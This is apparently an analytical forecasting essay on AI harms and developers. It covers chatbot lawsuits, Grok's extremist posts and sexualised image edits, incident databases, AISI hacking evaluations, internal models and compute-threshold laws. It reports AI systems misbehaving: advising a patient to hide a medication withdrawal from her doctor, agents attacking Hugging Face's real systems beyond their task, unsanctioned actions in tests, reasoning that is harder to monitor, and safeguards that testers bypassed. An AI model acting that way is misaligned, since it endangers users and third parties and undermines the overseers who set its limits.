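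All the cases in the coordinated proceeding arise from GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update*. For over a year, GPT-4o was the model most people got when they opened ChatGPT, so one would expect it to account for most of the cases even if it were no worse than other models. OpenAI removed it from the consumer app on 13 February 2026, the day after the death of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy. Her parents allege that GPT-4o planned a 25-day withdrawal from her medication and advised her not to tell her doctor, as IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports. OpenAI called her death heartbreaking and pointed out that the model has been discontinued.

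### Grok's posts and pictures

The cause of Grok's antisemitic posts is clearer than that of any of the deaths. On 8 July 2025 Grok's account on X praised Hitler, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI apologised and said that a change outside the model had restored old instructions for about 16 hours. Those instructions told Grok not to fear offending the politically correct and to match the tone of the post it was answering, so it gave extremist replies to extremist posts.

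The model was the same before, during and after those hours, so greater capability can't explain the posts. Grok had a problem with a similar cause in May, when it brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said at the time that an employee had changed Grok's instructions without permission. Changing one line of the instructions can alter every reply at once, and it doesn't require the testing that usually precedes a new model.

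The harm was larger the following winter. In late December 2025, X made it easy to edit any picture on the network with Grok. People replied to women's photographs asking Grok to put the women in bikinis or see-through clothes, and Grok published the results under the original posts, where the women and their followers could see them.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, examined a random sample of 20,000 of the 4.6 million images Grok posted over 11 days. It estimated that about 3 million were sexualised and that about 23,000 of these appeared to show children. The estimate for children rests on about 100 images in the sample, so chance alone makes it uncertain by roughly a fifth in either direction. The group didn't look at the requests behind the images, so the 3 million figure doesn't measure how many real people were undressed without their consent. The *New York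 Times* made a lower estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women over nine days.

On 9 January 2026 X began allowing only paying subscribers to request images from Grok in replies, which the British government called insulting to victims. Five days later X said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes. By then Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked Grok. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general followed two days later, and the European Commission opened proceedings against X on 26 January. In February French prosecutors searched X's offices in Paris. xAI, now part of SpaceX, has since changed its name to SpaceX Super Intelligence, according to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026).

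Capability was a real but limited cause of the harm. By 2025 image models could change someone's clothes on request and keep the face recognisable, which had once taken skill. Google's and OpenAI's models could also do this, and *Wired* found people who had got round the companies' rules to make similar pictures. But neither company had built the ability into a social network that set weak limits and published the results automatically.

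### What a million people a week means

In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. It had about 800 million weekly users, so

$$800{,}000{,}000 \times 0.0015 = 1{,}200{,}000$$

OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users, or 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The first share, 0.15%, would be 1.8 million people a week among the 1.2 billion weekly users reported in December 2026, but that share may have changed since OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o.

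The 1.2 million is an estimate of how many distressed people use ChatGPT, though people often quote it as if ChatGPT had harmed them all. Suicidal thoughts are common. According to US government surveys, about 3.7 million American adults, or roughly 1.4%, made a suicide plan in 2023. A product used by a tenth of humanity will have many such people among its users.

The estimate is also sensitive to mistakes by the software that detects these conversations. Suppose that 0.10% of users are planning suicide, and that the detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 0.10% of everyone else. It would flag 0.19% of users, and more than half of those would be false alarms. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change the figures considerably. The weekly number also leaves the yearly total uncertain, since it could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people appeared every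 week, to 62 million, if they were different people each time.

The harm from ChatGPT depends on how many people ended up worse off than they would have been without it. If one in a million of these weekly users died because of something in the conversation, that would be about 62 deaths a year. One in 10,000 would be about 6,200. Conversations might also prevent deaths. In a 2024 survey of 1,006 students who used Replika, a companion chatbot, 3% said it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts, though self-reports like these are weak evidence.

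National statistics won't show whether ChatGPT raises or lowers the number of suicides. About 727,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, or about 9 in every 100,000. At that rate, about 72,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million users would die by suicide in a year even if the chatbot had no effect. A 1% change in either direction would mean 720 deaths, far more than all the lawsuits cover, but would be hard to distinguish from ordinary yearly variation. OpenAI could learn more by comparing users who happened to get different versions of the model, as it already does to see which version people prefer.

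### Incident counts

Databases of AI incidents seem to offer a fairer way to compare developers. The best known, the AI Incident Database, collects news reports, groups those about the same event and lists the companies allegedly involved. The news site Cybernews reviewed the database's 346 incidents from 2025 and found ChatGPT named in 35 and Grok, Claude and Gemini in 11 each. The table divides these counts by each assistant's approximate number of monthly users in 2026.

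| Chatbot | Incidents in 2025 | Monthly users in 2026 | Incidents per 100 million users |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 35 | Just over 1 billion | About 3 |
| Gemini | 11 | About 1 billion | About 1 |
| Claude | 11 | 56 million | About 20 |
| Grok | 11 | 50 million | About 22 |

The adjustment moves ChatGPT from clearly the worst to second best. But the adjusted ranking isn't reliable either, because it makes Claude look about as harmful as Grok. Several of Claude's incidents are known because Anthropic published reports on criminals and spies who had misused it. A developer that searched less thoroughly for misuse, or didn't publish what it found, would have had fewer recorded incidents.

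Journalists also write more about famous products, and victims are more likely to recognise their names. About half of the year's incidents involved deepfakes, and reports of these often don't identify the software. Someone who makes a fake video at home with an open-weight model may leave nothing to connect the video with the model's developer. The database also counts events, not victims, so an incident involving a lawyer's invented citation can count as much as one involving three million pictures.

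### Company age, audience or product decisions

Character.AI was two years old when Sewell Setzer died, and xAI was two when Grok praised Hitler. OpenAI was nine when Adam Raine died, but it had been selling a chatbot for less than three years. These cases might suggest that young companies are careless, and Google's years of keeping its own chatbot private give that idea some support.

But incumbents have made very similar mistakes. Reuters reported in August 2025 that Meta's internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children, and that a 76-year-old man had a fatal fall on his way to meet a Meta chatbot that claimed to be a real woman. Google now faces similar accusations in a lawsuit from the parents of a 13-year-old who allegedly exchanged thousands of messages a month with Gemini on a school laptop. They say Gemini helped her plan her suicide,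 which she did not attempt, according to Common Dreams' *'Should Terrify All of Us'*. Google replied that it builds helpline information into its AI search features.

The number of users explains why OpenAI has so many cases, but not why Character.AI had so many for its size. In early 2026 Character.AI, which had recently had about 20 million monthly users, was settling five families' lawsuits. OpenAI, with about 800 million weekly users, faced the 12 coordinated cases. Character.AI therefore had one case for every 4 million users and OpenAI had one for every 67 million, so Character.AI's rate was about 17 times higher. The comparison is rough, because some of the same lawyers worked on both sets of cases and had sued Character.AI first. Long daily use probably explains part of the gap, but Character.AI's product encouraged it.

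Product decisions best explain the record of harm, because in several cases the harm changed when a decision changed and little else did. Grok's behaviour changed between 7 and 8 July, while xAI's age and Grok's number of users stayed about the same. One update made ChatGPT flatter its users, and it improved when OpenAI withdrew the update. The deaths don't allow such a clear comparison, and the case for blaming them on product decisions still depends partly on allegations that OpenAI disputes.

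A forecaster would have had some warning of these decisions. In August 2025, four months before the flood of pictures on X, xAI added a "spicy" mode to its image and video generator. A reporter at *The Verge* tried it on the first day and got a topless video of Taylor Swift without asking for nudity.

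## Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra

Breaking into a company's network without human help requires a frontier model, unlike any of the harms from ChatGPT, Character.AI or Grok. Until April 2026, no model had done this from start to finish, even on a small, weakly defended test network built by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). By December, two OpenAI models had succeeded on AISI's hardest network in every run they completed.

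### How AISI tests hacking

AISI mainly uses two kinds of exercise. In a capture-the-flag task, a model must find a weakness in one system and use it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. In a cyber range, which simulates a whole network, the model must carry out many such steps in sequence. AISI's 32-step simulation of a company network is called The Last Ones. AISI also tested open-weight models on it.

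Success on a range can jump even when skill improves gradually. Suppose all 32 steps are equally hard and one failure ends the attack. A model that gets 96.3% of steps right then finishes about 30% of the time:

$$0.963^{32} \approx 0.30$$

At 98.4%, it finishes about 60% of the time. A forecaster who counted only completed attacks would see none for a long time and then a sudden increase.

### Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5

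Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, it was the first model to finish the cyber range The Last Ones, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also solved 73% of the expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. But it failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. The ranges had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them.

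AISI published its results for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on 30 April, according to Digital Today. On the hardest short tasks, GPT-5.5 averaged 71.4%, while Mythos Preview averaged 68.6%, a little below its score in the first report. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* adds that GPT-5.5 was the second model to finish one of the ranges, which suggested to AISI that the recent gains weren't limited to one family of models.

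In May AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. It finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to the AISI post quoted in Shah's (2026) *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. With only ten attempts each, a gap that large in Anthropic's favour would occur by chance nearly one time in five if the two models were equally good. Cooling Tower is somewhat better evidence that Anthropic was ahead, since no other model had finished it.

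AISI's report on GPT-5.5 came only 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, but the true lag could have been longer. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Dario Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June and probably gave up much of a several-month lead. OpenAI must also have had GPT-5.5 for some time before releasing it, but the published record doesn't show how long.

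AISI underestimated the growth of AI hacking ability throughout this period. It measures the length of hacking tasks a model can complete reliably, based on how long they take a human. In November 2025 it estimated that this length doubled every 8 months, or grew about 2.8-fold a year. By February it had revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

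### Restriction, release and delay

Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to a limited group of defensive partners, under its Project Glasswing programme (Airbus Protect, 2026). OpenAI offered a version of GPT-5.5 to everyone, and relied on safeguards to refuse worrying hacking requests unless they came from people it had vetted.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, dismissed Anthropic's approach as fear-based marketing, comparing it to announcing a bomb and selling a shelter. But outsiders could not easily tell whether OpenAI's own approach was safe. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI's experts found a general way around GPT-5.5's safeguards in only six hours. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, but AISI couldn't properly test the final version. Transformer also cites a leak involving Mythos as a reason to doubt Anthropic's security,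 and argues that no developer should make these decisions alone.

Other critics thought the alarm over Mythos was exaggerated. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) mentions their argument that GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released, did about as well on a range of hacking benchmarks. That release is weak evidence that the capability was harmless, because the public never had unrestricted use of it. A few months without serious harm could equally mean that the safeguards worked.

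OpenAI was more cautious with its next large advance. On 7 August, it said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it couldn't rule out a "Critical" rating for a coming model, Astra. A model can earn that rating by exploiting unknown flaws in many hardened systems, or by planning and carrying out a novel attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the rating, which the company had never given to a model before.

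By then, one of OpenAI's own tests had gone wrong. In July, agents working on a hacking benchmark attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. *AI creators race to understand their creations* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that one agent noted that the attack was outside its task but continued because the task seemed impossible and other agents were doing the same. Astra wasn't involved, but OpenAI paused some of its frontier training for two weeks, including part of Astra's, and didn't restart one large training run until 28 August. Also in July, Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during an AISI test. AISI reported that no harm resulted.

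OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first warning. Selected organisations got it that day, and OpenAI promised in *GPT-6 Astra* that paying ChatGPT users would get it within days. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced hacking abilities. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to bypass safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, leaving about one in twelve for other filters to catch. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%.

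The safety evidence was mixed in other ways. OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date, meaning the one most likely to respect the limits people set for it. Later that month, AISI found that Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. According to Rediff, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research called the design reportedly behind this "the single worst development for AI security and safety to date".

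| Model | Developer's announcement | Who could use it at first |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | Selected defensive partners |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | The general public, with hacking help limited to vetted users |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 August 2026, released 3 September | Selected organisations, then paying users, with advanced hacking limited to testers |

### AISI's hardest network

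AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The range simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. In AISI's earlier ranges, the designers had planted a route to the target, but Zero Energy had no planted route. The models were given only a goal, which was to take control of the research part of the network, and had to work out everything else.

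AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. On 1 December it reported that two had succeeded. The run counts below come from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

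| | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 11 of 11 completed | 12 of 12 |
| Median time | 42.6 hours | 15.4 hours |
| Median cost | $429 | $168 |

GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in a row don't prove that it always succeeds, but a model that succeeds less than about 78% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of such a streak.

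The conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their safeguards, and the network had automatic defences but nobody monitoring it. A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended, though they still had no passwords. The network was much smaller and simpler than most companies' networks and used no cloud services. The test therefore shows what these models can do from inside a network, but provides little evidence about whether they could break in from outside or evade a good security team.

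AISI nevertheless thinks the results understate the models' abilities, since the models could do better with a bigger budget or a human guide. Peter Haigh of the NCSC said it was possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves.

Zero Energy also bears on whether OpenAI was right to rate Astra "Critical". In September the security firm Irregular had found that Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* says this didn't extend to successful attacks on fully hardened ones, but OpenAI's experts reported working attacks on a hardened browser and operating system. "Hardened" has no fixed meaning, so the two findings could both be accurate. Zero Energy closely matches the second route to the rating, a novel attack by a model given only a goal, so OpenAI's judgement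 looks sound despite the head start.

AISI's published results on Zero Energy cover only OpenAI's models. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, and it may be at least as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra. The April results put the lag between the two firms at a few weeks, but there is no comparable figure for December.

### Popular assistants and dangerous models

A forecast that favored the maker of the most popular assistant would have done fairly well, because OpenAI developed both ChatGPT and Astra. But in April, Anthropic, whose Claude had far fewer users, developed the first model to finish AISI's range. Neither Google nor Meta set any of these records, despite the popularity of their assistants.

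The models in AISI's tests also weren't the products most people used. Mythos Preview went only to selected partners. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50* reports that OpenAI replied to the December results by pointing out that the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra has tighter limits and that users need separate approval for its hacking features.

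That distinction is less reassuring for Astra than for Mythos Preview, because millions of people could use a version of Astra with safeguards limiting access to its full abilities. A company that restricts access has to vet a limited group of partners and protect the model from theft, while one that releases the model widely also has to stop every determined user from getting past its safeguards.

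### Stronger models inside the companies

Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios that both firms had models far more powerful than Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to more than two dozen people familiar with the firms' internal debates. Many employees no longer believed that the companies could release these models safely, and the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

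OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

The sources were anonymous, and worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a reporter. But public evidence supports the central claim. The Claude that helped prove the Riemann hypothesis was an unreleased research version, and OpenAI's published record of its models includes an internal one beyond GPT-6.2 Astra. Mills also reports that unreleased models carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

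A ranking of public models can therefore put the wrong developer first. At the recent pace of progress, a firm that holds a model back for four months looks about five points weaker on the ECI than it is. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were level in November, but if one firm's internal models were four months ahead of its public ones and the other's were one month ahead, the first firm's internal models would lead by nearly four points.

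Outsiders can also miss a change in the pace of progress when models are unreleased. METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It thought AI's contribution to the research probably explained most of the increase. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford as saying that the acceleration appears only when internal models are included. The public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos, with progress otherwise at the old rate.

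Readers can't fully check METR's conclusion. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. That is a legitimate worry in a race, but the removal leaves outsiders relying on METR's judgement. Anthropic has since proposed regular figures on how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a first set.

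### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

In November OpenAI published something developers normally keep secret, the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. It measures the loss as log-perplexity on a sample of its own code that the models haven't seen. If a model gives the correct next token a probability of *p*<sub>i</sub> at each of *n* places in the text, then

$$\text{log-perplexity} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p_i$$

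A lower figure means better predictions. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, one can convert each figure back into a typical probability. The abilities in the table come from *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability that appeared |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
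| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | Not yet known |

Small improvements in prediction have come with very large changes in what models can do, and Pachocki admits that nobody could tell beforehand which ability would appear at which level.

*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to the figures. METR's estimate of a sevenfold acceleration comes from the slopes of these lines, which fall by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one.

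The cause of the change is less clear. Pachocki attributes it mostly to years of research and investment in computing, and less to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the latest models. In *gw's Shortform*, the anonymous LessWrong commenter gw (2026) criticises METR for leaving out a mundane explanation, which is that OpenAI struggled to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved its problems and applied two years of accumulated ideas at once. If so, the steep part of the curve is partly due to a backlog, and the pace should fall again once OpenAI has worked through it. This seems at least as plausible as a runaway process, and it fits Pachocki's explanation. According to Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. Mowshowitz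 doubts this but notes that the sample of code is small.

Pretraining loss also does not measure much of what makes a model capable. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, compared OpenAI's figures with Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| OpenAI model | Log-perplexity | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
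| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three predict text almost equally well, but o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o because OpenAI gave it far more reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 predicts text best of the four but is weaker than both reasoning models.

Loss can also show a break that capability scores do not. OpenAI's loss has one in 2026, but the ECI and a second capability index don't. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers. A forecaster with only the loss curve would see a dramatic acceleration at OpenAI instead of the steady progress in the capability scores.

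### The calls to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calling on developers to improve their models more slowly. He proposed outside evaluators with the same access as employees, common safety standards and international coordination on the rate of progress. Altman promised to accept such evaluators, and Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis also endorsed the essay, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI vs Anthropic vs Gemini vs Grok*.

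In November Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on log-perplexity and other measurements, and cross each limit only after reaching a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. In response, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on loss. His comparison shows that such a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 before the stronger o3. He also thought developers could manipulate the measure, and that a cap on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which can teach a model to cheat for rewards. He preferred to combine capability tests, resident auditors and a waiting period before a developer uses a new model to build the next.

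Anthropic announced on 30 November that it had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research that makes future models more capable, and it wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

Some critics called the September agreement a cartel, and the leading companies would indeed gain from a rule that freezes everyone's position. Others doubted that anything would slow down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay and two more models within the following three weeks. Its published timeline still put recursive self-improvement, where AI builds its own successors, in early 2027.

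Tech Trenches, a technology blog, makes the more basic objection that nobody outside Anthropic can check that the delay happened, because outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, as a risk to investors. The disclosure is some evidence that the delay is real, because false statements in a prospectus carry legal penalties, but it doesn't show how much safer the delay will make the model. Resident evaluators would answer part of Tech Trenches' objection if they could publish their findings.

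Mowshowitz thinks the plan is too weak even if Anthropic carries it out. In his response, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he argues that Anthropic encourages its rivals to copy its safety practices but also gives them a reason to race towards superintelligence, and that the practices aren't good enough to justify the race.

### If the leaders held back

If Anthropic and OpenAI kept training their best models but stopped releasing them, they would still matter most. They would have the most dangerous models, and the public would know less about them. Mills reports that people inside and outside the companies are debating a version of this, in which the companies would keep future frontier models internal and outsiders would benefit only through particular products. This would reduce misuse by customers, but it wouldn't have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

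Delays in training would shift attention to other developers, and the effect would depend on how long the delays lasted. If only Anthropic waited six weeks, it could lose first place to OpenAI, because AISI's report on GPT-5.5 came 23 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Six weeks is much shorter than the lag of open-weight models, which AISI put at 4 to 7 months for hacking. But waiting 90 days before each new generation would add up to about six months after two generations. Moonshot and Z.ai, which an American law wouldn't bind, might then catch up.

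They might not get there that quickly, because followers learn partly from the leaders' published methods and their models' answers, and both would become scarcer if the leaders slowed down. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* questions whether open-weight developers would accept a shared limit, and Amodei's September essay left open what would happen if a pause gave a Chinese developer the advantage. Musk's SpaceX would also be worth watching, because it could train a bigger model quickly if it stopped renting out so much of its computing power.

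A pause at the frontier would come too late to keep Astra's hacking abilities within a few companies. Haigh expects open-weight models to match those abilities during 2027. The developers to watch would then include whichever one first publishes the weights of such a model, even if it never catches up with Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal models.

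## Training compute as a legal test of which developer matters

Lawmakers have to choose which developers to watch before one of them publishes the weights of a dangerous model, and so far they have chosen mostly by training compute. Such a rule is in effect a forecast that the worst dangers will come from whoever uses the most compute. The European Union, California and New York have each written one into law, and there are now enough models to check these forecasts against.

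### The three tests

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on any "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, the law presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, though the developer can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a smaller model that is just as capable or influential, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent experts. Its criteria, listed in Hannes Snellman's *Chapter V*, include how many people use the model, how autonomous it is and which tools it can operate.

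A developer of such a model has to test it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and guard it against theft. Publishing the weights doesn't remove these duties. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce them by demanding information, running its own tests, having a model recalled or imposing fines. It sent its first formal requests that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some were about safety and security, and others went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

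California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and counts any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. The full text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, creates two levels of duty. Anyone who has started training a model above the threshold is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about the model when releasing it. Frontier developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. A frontier developer is "large" if it and companies under common control had combined revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Large developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, summarise their tests for catastrophic risk, and regularly send the state an assessment of the risks from models they use internally. In the three laws, only this last duty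 and New York's copy of it are aimed so directly at unreleased models.

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now uses the same two thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement and share the cost of supervision. The state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

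| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, or designated | Above 10<sup>26</sup> | Above 10<sup>26</sup> |
| Who has the full duties | Developer of any covered model | Covered developers with revenue above $500 million | Covered developers with revenue above $500 million |
| Largest fine | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
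| Status in December 2026 | In force, with fines possible since August | In force since January | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The American fines are very small for these companies. In the first half of 2026 Anthropic spent about $33 million a day on computing for training, research and internal use, so California's maximum fine would pay for about 44 minutes of it. Three per cent of Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of the year would be about $1 billion. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI makes the more basic complaint that no law requires a developer's safety practices to be good enough. California and New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, but not for writing a weak one.

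New York's first version was tougher than the final law and set a threshold of $100 million in spending on compute to train frontier models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. A developer that met it counted as large. The bill also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would change it. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the March 2026 amendment replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. The amended text has no distillation clause.

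### Five models and two lines

The table applies the European and Californian compute thresholds to Epoch AI's compute estimates and lists each model's ECI score. It shows which models exceed each threshold, but not what the law requires of each one, since some, such as GPT-4, are older than all three laws.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Above the EU line? | Above California's line? |
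|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 126 | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version | 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 142 | No | No |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | 5.0 × 10<sup>26</sup> (speculative) | 147 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> (speculative) | 150 | Yes | No |
| Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | 5.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 148 | No | No |

GPT-4 is above the EU's compute threshold and Kimi K2.5 is below it, although K2.5 scores 22 points higher on capability. That gap is larger than the uncertainty in the scores, since the bottom of Epoch AI's range for K2.5 is 11 points above the top of its range for GPT-4. K2.5 is not an isolated case. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, Z.ai's GLM-4.7 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were each trained with between 4.2 and 4.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, less than half the EU threshold. All of these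 models are open-weight.

Of the five models, only Grok 4 is above California's compute threshold. GPT-5, the most capable of the five, is below it, but the estimate of its training compute is uncertain, and it would be above the threshold if OpenAI had used about one and a half times as much. The law could still apply to OpenAI, because a company qualifies as a frontier developer if any one of its models is above the threshold.

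Outsiders can't repeat this exercise for most of the strongest models of 2026. Epoch AI has no compute estimate for most of the year's closed models, so only the developers know whether those models exceed the threshold.

### How a model below the line gets ahead

Developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation. If a given ability takes *C*<sub>0</sub> operations today and methods become *g* times as efficient each year, then after *t* years it takes

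$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{g^{t}}$$

With an illustrative *g* = 3, matching GPT-4 three years later would take 7.8 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, far below the EU line. A model trained just under the line at that point would be as good as one trained with 2.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP three years earlier. Stronger and stronger models can therefore stay below a fixed line, even as growing compute budgets push more models above it. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold for such improvements when necessary, but the version consolidated in July 2026 still sets it at 10<sup>25</sup>.

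Distillation saves compute too, and the EU leaves most of the saving out of its count. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to include the compute used to generate private training data, even for answers they later discard. They may leave out the compute that trained the model which wrote those answers. The part that counts is tiny. Suppose a company collects 150 million answers, each 2,000 tokens long, from a model with 100 billion active parameters. Writing a token takes roughly two operations per active parameter, so the company must count

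$$2 \times (100 \times 10^{9}) \times 2{,}000 \times (150 \times 10^{6}) = 6 \times 10^{22}\ \text{FLOP}$$

which is 0.6% of the EU line.

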